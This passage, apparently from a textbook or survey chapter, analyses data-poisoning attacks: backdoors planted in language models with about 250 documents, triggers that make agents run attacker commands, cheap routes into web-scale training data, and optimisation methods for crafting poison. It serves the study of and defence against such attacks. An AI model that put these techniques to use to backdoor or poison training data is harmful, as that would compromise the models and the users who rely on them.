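Backdoors seem to behave differently, and the formula for SpamBayes shows how this is possible. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 82 junk emails to raise the raw score of a client's surname to 0.8. In a mailbox ten times as large, with ten times as many ham emails containing the surname, the attacker would need 814. But if the attacker uses a made-up word that occurs in no genuine email, one junk email gives that word a raw score of 1 in a mailbox of any size. The filter's adjustment for rare words depends only on how many emails contain the word, so the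 size of the mailbox doesn't affect that either. The poison has to outweigh only the clean data that carry information about the same word.

Neural networks don't count words like this, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the main finding of Souly and colleagues. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which is roughly the best amount for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

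Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor by measuring how much the perplexity of the output rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models trained on the standard amount, but this made little difference.

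This result rules out a requirement that the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the training data, but the number of documents needed may still vary with model size. Since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, the threshold could be near 110 for the smallest model and near 240 for the largest. Souly and colleagues call the number "near-constant". The backdoor was similarly strong at all sizes, so a large increase is unlikely within the range they tested, which ends at 13 billion parameters.

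The behaviour was also very simple. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments they tried a backdoor that switches the language from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

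Their fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. However, the extra examples were harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests the model was trained to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals, which are the clean examples most similar to the poison.

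*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for teaching models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer "Sure" after a trigger, in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger commercial model, learned to answer "Sure" from about the same number but then stopped without writing anything harmful, so reaching the threshold did not guarantee harmful output.

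Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and put their models through a full course of clean training after the poisoning. Their poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, or about 500,000 documents. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the file-path trigger made the finished agent run the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A second trigger, an odd string of characters, worked on only 10.5%. They also tested smaller doses with this weaker trigger, using a single training run for each dose. Success fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at a tenth of it, and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise.

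Hu's 2,500 poisoned documents contained nearly as many tokens as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues, because Hu's were much shorter. Hu's came to about 500,000 tokens, while the 250 averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. Hu's success rate of 1.4% with 2,500 documents is therefore not strong evidence that complex behaviour needs far more poison than gibberish does. The attacks also differed in their triggers, later training and test of success, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of complexity. Hu's experiments also can't show whether success depends on the poisoned share of the training data or the number of poisoned documents, because every training set had the same size.

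An analyst should state the number of poisoned examples, their length and the size of the clean dataset, so that readers can also work out the poisoned share of the data. For attacks that use a rare trigger, the evidence so far suggests that the number is the better measure, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For attacks that damage a model's overall quality, the share is the better starting point.

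### Reaching web-scale training data

A budget of 250 documents is only realistic if the attacker can get that many into the training set. Carlini and colleagues studied this for ten popular datasets. Publishers often release an image collection as a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The owner of an address can change the image after the list is published, and some addresses are on expired domains that anyone can buy.

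At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for no more than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, or 40 times as many as Carlini and colleagues used in their simulated attack. They also bought a few domains to count downloads, without serving any poisoned images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues also examined Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots can capture a malicious edit before an editor removes it. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the documents in an English snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They consider such high rates unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans abusive users. Wikipedia is also a small part of modern training data. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection,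 so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of that collection.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the domain attack and found none. The most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets published digital fingerprints of their images, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed. This stops the attack, but it can also discard harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of these matched the originals exactly. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing.

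*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considers an attacker who leaves comments on other people's web pages. Whether a comment ends up in a training set depends on three things. The page must have comments, the comment must survive the conversion of the page to plain text, and the page must pass the developer's filters. The paper estimates these probabilities from a sample of crawled pages and the published filters of Dolma 3:

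$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would take roughly 190,000 attempts. To allow for error, the paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, but it doesn't give a cost.

This estimate could be too low or too high. Most of the failed attempts are on pages without comments, which a real attacker could skip. But the researchers posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators and anti-bot systems would block. Other developers may also use stricter filters.

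The figure of 250 is a more serious problem, because it comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of gibberish, whereas the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the paper, rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the false claims in more natural comments survived. The best evidence on how many documents an attacker needs therefore comes from a kind of poison that is unlikely to survive such rewriting.

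The paper tested natural-sounding poison separately, by training models to prefer one company over its competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens increased the preference for the attacker's company by 11.2 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% increased it by 19.0. After clean instruction tuning, the increases shrank to 2.3 and 2.6 points. Larger models in this study lost more of the effect than smaller ones, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor, so model size alone doesn't determine whether poison lasts.

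### Owners who poison their own data

Some people alter their own data before publishing it so that nobody can train a useful model on it. For example, a photographer might add a pattern to every picture that is too faint to bother viewers, but a model trained on these pictures should perform badly on unaltered ones. Researchers call such data "unlearnable examples".

The four-part model can describe this case, although the "attacker" is protecting their own property and the "victim" may be using it without permission. The photographer's goal is a high loss on clean pictures. Their capability is to change every picture in the training data, with a strict limit on the size of each change. D_c contains all the photographer's pictures and D is empty, because the victim trains on D′_c alone. Lu and colleagues note that this apparently minor difference from ordinary poisoning can greatly affect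 an attack's design and performance.

The photographer controls 100% of the training set only if the victim uses no other data. If a company mixes 500 altered pictures with a million from elsewhere, the photographer controls 0.05% of the training set, and the pictures may do little harm to the company's model. In that case, a photographer who wanted to ruin the model has failed, but one who only wanted their pictures to contribute nothing to it may have succeeded.

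The company also has the advantage of acting second. The photographer has to publish without knowing which algorithm the company will use, and can't alter copies that others have already downloaded. The company can wait, try several algorithms, or process the pictures to remove the pattern. Lu and colleagues mention criticism that unlearnable examples provide "a false sense of security". Tests against today's algorithms can't rule this out, because the pictures also have to withstand any algorithm that someone tries later.

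## The attack strategy as an optimisation problem

Once an analyst has fixed the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, finding the strategy becomes a calculation. Muñoz-González and colleagues write it as

$$D_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D'_c \in \Phi(D_c)} A(D'_c, \theta)$$

Here A expresses the goal, θ the knowledge and Φ(D_c) the capability, and the solution D_c* is the strategy. The formula uses "∈" instead of "=" because several datasets may maximise A.

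To find the value of A for a candidate dataset, the attacker has to work out what the victim would learn from it. Poisoning is therefore a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_{D'_c \in \Phi(D_c)} L(\hat{D}_{val}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w'} \mathcal{L}(\hat{D}_{tr} \cup D'_c,\, w')$$

The inner problem is the victim's training, which finds the parameters that minimise the training objective 𝓛 (the loss plus any regularisation penalty) on the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned data so that these parameters have a high loss on clean validation data. The attacker splits whatever clean data they have into D̂_tr, for simulating the training, and D̂_val, for measuring the damage. For an error-specific attacker, only the outer objective changes.

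Lu and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads, choosing the poison in anticipation of the victim's training. Lu and colleagues also tried the reverse order on a convolutional network (a common type of neural network for images) that reads handwritten digits. The attack then lowered accuracy by 0.47 percentage points instead of 1.11.

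The nesting makes the problem hard to solve with ordinary methods because the poisoned data affect the validation loss only through the trained parameters ŵ. If a search changes the poisoned data but holds ŵ fixed, the validation loss does not change. The search therefore has to account for how ŵ responds to changes in the data.

### A learner that estimates a mean

To illustrate the two levels, suppose a learner estimates the average of ten numbers. Nine are clean and average 0, and the attacker chooses the tenth, x, between −5 and 5. The inner problem is to find the w that minimises the sum of squared distances to the ten numbers. The solution is their mean, w = x/10.

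Suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be as far from 0 as possible in either direction. The objective is then

$$A = w^2 = \frac{x^2}{100}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dx} = \frac{x}{50}.$$

The highest possible value is 0.25, at x = 5 and at x = −5.

Researchers usually look for such points by gradient ascent, which starts at one point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the gradient. At x = 1 the gradient is positive, so a search that starts there moves right until it reaches 5. A search that starts at x = −1 moves left until it reaches −5. A search that starts at x = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero, so it returns the least harmful attack. An evaluator who ran only this last search would conclude that nobody can poison the learner.

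A search can also fail less visibly. If the attacker can only choose numbers from −5 to 4, a search from x = 1 ends at 4, where A is 0.16. No small change to x improves on this, but x = −5 gives 0.25. Searching from several random starting points reduces the risk. In this example, each start has a 4/9 chance of leading to the worse answer, so all five of five starts would fail less than 2% of the time. An attack on images has hundreds or thousands of numbers to choose, and nobody knows in advance how many starts are enough.

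### Implicit differentiation

For the mean, the result of training has a formula that can be differentiated directly. Most learners have no such formula, but implicit differentiation can still give the derivative. At the end of successful training, the slope of the training objective is zero, since otherwise a small change in w would lower the objective further. If the attacker moves x slightly, w has to move to keep the slope at zero.

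In the example, the slope of the sum of squares is 20w − 2x. Differentiating the condition 20w − 2x = 0 with respect to x gives 20(dw/dx) − 2 = 0, so dw/dx = 1/10. The derivative of w² with respect to w is 2w, or x/5. Multiplying this by dw/dx gives x/50, as before.

For a model with p parameters, the number 20 becomes the Hessian, a p × p matrix of second derivatives. The gradient for a poisoned example x is then

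$$\nabla_x A = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L.$$

The last factor describes how the validation loss changes with the parameters, and the rest describes how the parameters change with the poisoned example.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied this idea to a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of its training examples. The attack copies a training image and flips its label. It then repeatedly moves the pixel values a small step along the gradient and retrains the classifier, until the validation loss stops rising noticeably. The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs the paper illustrates, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping the label alone did. Results varied a lot across random samples of the data, so these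 figures show what is possible and are not typical values.

The method has several limits. It finds local maxima, and a badly chosen starting image can turn into one that has no influence on the boundary. The gradient is then zero and the search stops, as it does at x = 0 in the example. The steps have to be tiny because the formula holds only while the same training examples determine the boundary. The attack also optimises one poisoned example at a time, although a set of examples designed together might do more damage. Its output is a list of feature values. For an image these are the pixels, but for a spam filter someone would still have to write an email with those features.

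The Hessian of a neural network is hard to invert because the network has so many parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that, with p parameters, inversion takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². For the large digit network in their transfer experiments, the Hessian would have more than 200 billion entries and fill about 800 gigabytes. Some methods avoid storing the matrix, but the derivation still assumes that training has reached a point of zero slope. Developers often stop training a neural network earlier, and the formula can then give a wrong gradient.

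### Back-gradient optimisation

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this assumption by differentiating through the training steps. Suppose the learner of the mean starts at w = 0 and takes three steps, each covering half the remaining distance to the best value, 0.1x. Its estimates are 0.05x, 0.075x and 0.0875x. The derivative of the last estimate with respect to x is 0.0875, compared with 0.1 for complete training. If the victim also stops after three steps, 0.0875 is the exact derivative.

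For a neural network, the calculation works backwards from the last training step to the first and needs the parameters at every step. Storing them all would take too much memory, so back-gradient optimisation runs the training in reverse and recovers each earlier set of parameters from the later one. In the example, a current estimate of 0.0875x means that the previous one was 2 × 0.0875x − 0.1x = 0.075x. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and Muñoz-González and colleagues needed between 60 and 200 steps for their simpler classifiers.

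This was the first poisoning attack to account for every layer of a deep network without using a surrogate, but the transfer experiments showed that it barely harmed that network. The experiment therefore established that the calculation is feasible, but not how vulnerable deep networks are.

The method requires that training change the parameters smoothly and that the attacker can run it in reverse. Reversal also magnifies rounding errors. In the example, each backward step doubles any error in w. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) mentions such numerical problems as a reason to avoid reversal.

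The attack is also slow because it still produces its poisoned examples one by one. Lu and colleagues ran it on a full dataset of handwritten digits with a poisoning budget of 3%. Against a small convolutional network, it took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

### Attacks on larger networks

Lu and colleagues made two changes to speed up the search. They alternate one attacker step, which uses the implicit gradient, with 20 ordinary training steps for the victim's model. The gradient is approximate because the model isn't fully trained before each attacker step. They also train a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, instead of adjusting each image separately, so the running time doesn't depend on how many images the attacker wants to poison.

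| Victim model, handwritten digits | Back-gradient attack | Attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 points in 27 hours | 2.79 points in 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer neural network | 0.37 points in 239 hours | 1.50 points in 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 0.09 points in 2,153 hours | 1.11 points in 75 hours |

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack lowered the accuracy of a larger network from 94.95% to 89.41%. This took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Lu and colleagues consider that the method needs too much computation for much larger networks or datasets, and would have liked a small poisoning budget to cause a much larger drop.

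They also tested a much easier version of the problem, in which the attacker maximises the same training loss that the victim minimises. Under this attack, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. An attacker can raise the training loss by adding examples that are hard to fit, but these don't necessarily make the model less accurate on clean images.

Engstrom and colleagues go further and calculate exact gradients through thousands of training steps. Ordinary software would have to store terabytes of intermediate results to do this, even for a simple digit classifier. Their algorithm saves the model's state at a few points and recomputes the rest by repeating parts of the training. For 1,024 steps, one version keeps only about 20 states at a time but takes roughly as much computation as 11 training runs.

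With standard training procedures, exact gradients were often infinite or useless for the search, because the trained model does not respond smoothly to changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the training, for example by using wider networks and scaling down their outputs, until small changes in the data had more predictable effects. Altering 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%. They reported that the best earlier attack reduced it only to 91%.

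This is a large improvement in the search, but it depends on favourable conditions. The attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which the researchers chose partly because it is easy to differentiate, and a real victim has no reason to choose it. The improvement is also hard to state as one number, since Lu and colleagues had already achieved a drop of 5.5 points with a different network and training procedure.

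In some systems, an attacker can send false gradients directly to the model during training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) constructs training examples that produce such gradients when the model trains on them. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced neural networks to the level of random guessing. An example's gradient depends on the model's current parameters, so an attacker who cannot follow the training as it happens would have trouble constructing such examples.

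Work on the general problem continues on a small scale. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the poisoning problem of Lu and colleagues to test a new solver, and *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests another on regression with 100 training points. The same difficulty arises outside classification. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers an agent that learns to act from recorded experience, and identifies the derivative of the trained agent with respect to the poison as the main obstacle.

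### Attacks that avoid the full problem

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that simpler methods have become attractive because the bilevel problem takes so much computation to solve. Most of these methods leave out the victim's training or replace it with something easier to calculate.

**Feature collision** suits a victim who fine-tunes only the classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network, written φ. The attacker starts from a training image x_b in the class that the model should wrongly assign to a target image z. The poisoned image x_p is the solution of

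$$\min_{x_p}\; \|\phi(x_p) - \phi(z)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x_p - x_b\|^2.$$

The first term brings the two internal representations together, the second keeps the poisoned image looking like x_b, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the victim's classifier learns the poisoned image's label, it will probably give the target the same label, because it receives nearly the same input for both. The attacker does not need to simulate the victim's training.

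The attack relies on φ being known and fixed. If the victim also retrains φ, the two representations can move apart. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), describes an improvement, the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images. A linear classifier's score for an average of points is the average of their scores. If three poisoned images score 1, 2 and 0.5 for the attacker's class, a target at their average scores about 1.17, so it falls into that class too. The survey reports that this attack, designed against several surrogates at once, succeeded half the time with 1% of the data poisoned, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's network.

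**Gradient matching** works on networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker trains a model on clean data, keeps its parameters w fixed, and calculates the change in w that would make it misclassify the target. The poisoned examples should push the parameters in the same direction. If D_t contains the target image with the attacker's label, the problem is

$$\max_{D'_c \in \Phi(D_c)} \cos\big(\nabla_w L(D_t, w),\; \nabla_w L(D'_c, w)\big).$$

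A cosine of 1 means that every small training step on the poison is also a step towards the attacker's goal. *Witches' Brew* (2020) introduced the method and used it to compromise models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Lu and colleagues call the method a "fixed follower" approach because it leaves out the victim's response to the poison.

For the learner of the mean, gradient matching finds the right direction but does not ensure that training ends at the attacker's target. Suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be 0.3. Starting from w = 0, every positive x pushes the estimate upwards, so the cosine is 1 for x = 1, x = 3 and x = 5. After complete training, only x = 3 gives an estimate of 0.3, while x = 5 gives 0.5.

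In **label flipping**, the attacker usually picks labels at random or by a rule of thumb instead of searching for the most damaging flips. Random flips can be far from the best choice. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, their neural networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy. But carefully chosen flips can be powerful if the attacker's goal is narrower. Zhao and colleagues report that the FLIP attack planted a backdoor with almost perfect success by changing 2% of the labels in datasets such as CIFAR-10.

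**Fixed triggers** need no optimisation at all. In BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, the attacker adds a trigger to a random selection of training images and gives them the label of a chosen class. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trigger:

- A patch trigger replaces a small group of neighbouring pixels, for example with a coloured square.
- A functional trigger changes the image by a formula, for example by blending in a faint pattern or warping the picture slightly.
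- A semantic trigger changes something in the scene and keeps the picture plausible, for example by adding a smile or a pair of sunglasses to a face.

An attacker can also optimise the trigger. One attack in the survey designs a patch that strongly activates chosen neurons in the network, which reduces the amount of poisoned data needed. Cinà and colleagues write the general version as a bilevel problem, so backdoor attacks can be either fixed or optimised.

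### When an attack is optimal

A computed attack is optimal under the general formula only if no other attack in Φ does more damage. This can be proved for some simple learners. In the example of the mean, w always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so A cannot exceed 0.25. The attack x = 5 reaches that value, so it is optimal. Nelson and colleagues could argue similarly for SpamBayes because adding a word to an attack email never lowers the spam score of a legitimate email.

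Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, look for this kind of guarantee in a more realistic model. Regularised logistic regression has exactly one best set of parameters, so they can replace the inner problem with the condition of zero slope and lose nothing. A solver then divides the possible attacks into smaller and smaller regions. For each region it calculates a ceiling, a level of damage that no attack in the region can exceed. The best attack found so far provides a floor, and Costa and colleagues measure the gap between the two as

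$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}{\text{floor}}.$$

If the gap is zero, the attack is optimal. In the earlier example of the learner of the mean, with x limited to the range from −5 to 4, an analyst who has found only x = 4 has a floor of 0.16, and the bound on w gives a ceiling of 0.25. The gap is 56%, so the worst attack could be up to 56% more damaging than the one the analyst found, and x = −5 does reach the ceiling.

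Costa and colleagues gave the solver an hour for each problem. Their reformulation produced much lower upper bounds than the direct version, but they stress that proving an attack optimal remains difficult. Earlier exact methods for ridge regression, a related model, had solved only toy examples. Finding a harmful attack was far easier. An ordinary local search with five random starts took less than a second on seven of their eight datasets. On the eighth, a collection of emails, the search took about a minute to find 69 poisoned examples that, when added to 1,380 clean ones, lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points.

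Even a certified attack is optimal only for the attacker's objective function A. On the email data, raising the poisoning budget from 5% to 20% increased this objective from about 908 to 998, but accuracy fell by almost the same amount at both budgets. Müller and colleagues also found in their experiments that a higher loss did not mean many more errors.

The attacks on neural networks described above come with no such ceiling, and direct evidence shows that some of them, though optimised, are not optimal. When Lu and colleagues gave the attacker 20 steps for each of the victim's training steps, the damage to the three-layer network rose from 1.50 to 1.71 points, but the attack took about ten times as much computation. Their attack on logistic regression lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points, while poison designed for the convolutional network lowered it by 3.22.

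### Strategy as a result and as a label

In the 2014 and 2017 versions, the attacker's strategy follows from their goal, knowledge and capability. Cinà and colleagues define strategy as how the attacker manipulates the data, and label each attack as bilevel, feature collision, label flipping or one of the trigger types. Zhao and colleagues likewise sort attacks into six families of algorithms: heuristics, label flipping, feature-space attacks, bilevel optimisation, influence-based methods and generative models.

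Once the assumptions are fixed, deriving the strategy leaves the analyst nothing to choose. Two analysts who agree on A, θ and Φ are looking for the same worst case, and neither can make a defence look good by picking a weak attack. This makes the derived strategy the better basis for a claim of security, but it is less useful as a description of what attackers do. The formula assumes an attacker with unlimited time to compute, and does not account for one who pastes a coloured square on some photographs because that is easy and works well enough.

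The labels describe such attackers well. They also help a defender choose a countermeasure, since a method that reconstructs triggers is useless against an attack without one. But a defender can't tell from a label how close an attack comes to the worst case. If a defence stops feature collision, an attacker with the same goal, knowledge and capability can switch to another procedure. The categories also overlap. For example, the attack by Lu and colleagues solves a bilevel problem, uses a generative network and leaves the training labels unchanged. Influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects a prediction, are closely related to implicit differentiation, although Zhao and colleagues list them as a separate family.

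Much of the conflict disappears if the analyst counts computing power as part of the attacker's capability. An attacker who cannot spend 90 days on a search may be rational to use a fixed trigger. The analyst can also write the trigger into Φ, so that the feasible set contains only datasets with that trigger. The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability then determine the strategy again, but the strategy covers only the remaining choices, such as which images to poison and how many.

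It also helps to record the search method, including its starting points and running time, separately from D_c*. A reader can then tell whether a defence has withstood every attack in Φ or only those that one algorithm found.

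## Putting the four parts together

The effect of changing an attacker's goal, knowledge, capability or strategy often depends on the other three. A filter simple enough to analyse by hand illustrates this.

### A filter with one threshold

Suppose a filter gives every item a score from 0 to 10 and accepts items that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold midway between the average score of the benign items in its training set and the average score of the malicious ones. With 100 benign items averaging 2 and 100 malicious items averaging 8, the threshold is 5. A complete attack model for this filter could be:

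- **Goal:** The attacker wants the filter to accept one malicious item that scores 6.
- **Knowledge:** The attacker knows both averages, both counts and the rule for the threshold.
- **Capability:** The attacker can add points labelled "benign", with any score up to 10.
- **Strategy:** The attacker gives every added point a score of 10, since higher scores raise the threshold more.

The threshold exceeds 6 once the benign average exceeds 4. If the attacker adds m points with score s, this requires

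$$\frac{100 \times 2 + m s}{100 + m} > 4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > \frac{200}{s - 4}.$$

With s = 10, the attack takes 34 points.

If only the attacker's capability changes, because the filter's owner now discards every "benign" point that scores above 6, the attacker's best option is s = 6, and the attack takes 101 points.

The next case returns to scores of up to 10 and changes only the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who believes that the benign average is 2.5 calculates that 26 points are enough and adds only that many, although they could add more. But these points raise the threshold only to 5.83, so the filter rejects the item.

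The final variation changes only the goal. The attacker now wants to get malicious items accepted in general, and these items' scores are spread evenly from 6 to 10. The 34 points that were enough to get the single item accepted let through only about 0.4% of malicious items. The attacker needs 100 points to let through a quarter of them and 300 to let through half.

### How the parts interact

Changing one part at a time from a single baseline can hide how the parts interact. For example, an attacker who knows only that the benign average lies between 1.5 and 2.5 has to prepare for 1.5. With scores of up to 10, this uncertainty adds 8 points to the number the attacker needs, raising it from 34 to 42. With scores of up to 6, it adds 25, raising the number from 101 to 126.

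Some goals are impossible under a given capability. If added points can score at most 6, the benign average always stays below 6 and the threshold below 7, so the attacker can never get an item that scores 7 accepted, even with better knowledge or a larger budget. If added points can score up to 10, getting the same item accepted takes 101 of them.

The goal also determines which capabilities are useful. An attacker who wants the filter to reject benign items has to lower the threshold. Adding points labelled "benign" with a score of 0 can lower it almost to 4, but no further, so benign items that score under 4 are safe. An attacker who can add points labelled "malicious" is much more dangerous. Adding 300 with a score of 0 lowers the threshold to 2, the average score of the benign items.

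### An intrusion detector under attack

Biggio and colleagues carried out a full analysis of this kind on a network intrusion detector in their 2014 paper. The detector learns from normal traffic and describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in its contents. It uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training packets. Raising a setting called γ shortens the reach of each training packet's influence. The designer has to choose between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01.

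The attacker model is:

- **Goal:** The attacker wants the detector to accept as many intrusions as possible, which is an indiscriminate integrity violation.
- **Knowledge:** The attacker knows the feature set and knows that the detector is a one-class classifier. The attacker does not know the training data or the trained parameters, and gets no feedback.
- **Capability:** The attacker can inject packets into the training data and control all their features. These packets can make up at most half of the training set. The attacker cannot alter legitimate packets, or disguise the later intrusions.
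- **Strategy:** The attacker injects as many packets as the limit allows, each with the same byte frequencies as an intrusion planned for later.

An attacker who uses real intrusions as training data risks losing them, because an operator should discard traffic from any period in which the system malfunctioned. But the attacker can shuffle the bytes of an intrusive packet, which makes it harmless and leaves its byte frequencies unchanged. This works only because the detector ignores byte order, so the attacker's knowledge of the features affects what they can get into the training set. Biggio and colleagues set the feature values directly instead of building such packets.

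They used 1,699,822 legitimate packets, which a web server collected over five days in 2006, and 205 malicious packets from known web intrusions. They trained the detector on the first 20,000 legitimate packets of day one, and tested it on the first 20,000 of day two and all 205 malicious packets. They then added more and more attack packets to the training set, until these made up half of its 40,000 packets.

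False alarms are a serious problem for a detector that checks every packet, so the study measured performance only at settings where at most 10% of legitimate packets cause an alarm. The measure, AUC10%, adds up the share of intrusions caught over this range and has a maximum of 0.1.

Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Its performance dropped suddenly as attack packets entered the training set, and fell below that of γ = 0.01 when they made up about 1% of it. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until attack packets exceeded 30% of the training set, and declined very slightly after that.

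Biggio and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. With γ = 0.5, the detector in effect accepts a small region around each training packet, so every attack packet leads it to accept the intrusion that packet imitates. With γ = 0.01, the boundary is smoother and follows the bulk of the traffic, and the attack packets lie far from it. The 1% figure fits this explanation, since it corresponds to about 200 attack packets, which they drew at random from the 205 malicious ones, with repetition. On average, about 63% of the test intrusions would then have an exact copy of their features in the training set.

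Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. The evidence against γ = 0.5 is strong, because one successful attack is enough to show a weakness. The evidence for γ = 0.01 is weaker, because they chose the attack strategy by a plausible argument rather than by solving an optimisation problem. Another attack with the same goal, knowledge and capability might do much more damage to the smoother detector that γ = 0.01 produces.

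### Security evaluation curves

The result of such a study is a security evaluation curve, a plot of a model's performance against the strength of the attack. In the intrusion study, the horizontal axis is the share of attack packets in the training set and the vertical axis is AUC10%. For the threshold filter, the axes could be the number of added points and the share of malicious items that the filter catches:

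| Points added | Caught if points score up to 10 | Caught if points score up to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% |
| 100 | 75% | 100% |
| 200 | 58% | 92% |
| 300 | 50% | 88% |

The value at zero attack strength is the result of an ordinary test, which cannot show how quickly performance will fall under attack. Biggio and colleagues also compared eight spam filters under an evasion attack that changes words in spam emails. All eight performed very similarly at zero, but their performance declined at very different rates. One was clearly the most robust at every attack strength, so the choice there is easy. When two curves cross, as in the intrusion study, the designer has to judge how strong an attack is likely to be.

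Each curve varies one limit on the attacker and keeps the rest of the model fixed, so it describes a family of attackers. The vertical axis also has to suit the attacker's goal. If the attacker only wants the item that scores 6 accepted, the threshold filter either accepts or rejects it, and the result changes at 34 points.

If the attacker may use less than the full budget, every attack possible with a smaller budget is also possible with a larger one, so the model's worst-case performance cannot improve as the budget grows. If measured performance under attack does improve by more than random variation would explain, the search has missed a better attack.

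### When two attacks are comparable

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, also poisoned intrusion detectors and described the attacker under the same four headings. The contents are quite different:

| | Biggio and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get intrusions accepted | Lower the accuracy and the detection rate |
| Knowledge | Features and type of classifier | Training data and the labels the detector returns, but not the learning algorithm |
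| Capability | Inject up to half of the training set | Inject a limited share of samples at each retraining |
| Strategy | Imitate planned intrusions | Place samples near the boundary between normal and abnormal |

If one of these attacks does more damage, the reason may be a better strategy, but it may also be that the attacker has more knowledge, a looser budget or an easier goal. The two studies also use different data and detectors. A comparison of strategies is fair only if the attackers have the same goal, knowledge and capability. To compare two defences, an evaluator should also either keep the strategy fixed or optimise it separately against each defence.

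For years, papers on poisoning image classifiers did not meet this standard. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original tests of four attacks. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. Two backdoor attacks, which disguise their poisoned images as ordinary ones, succeeded 86% and 69% of the time.

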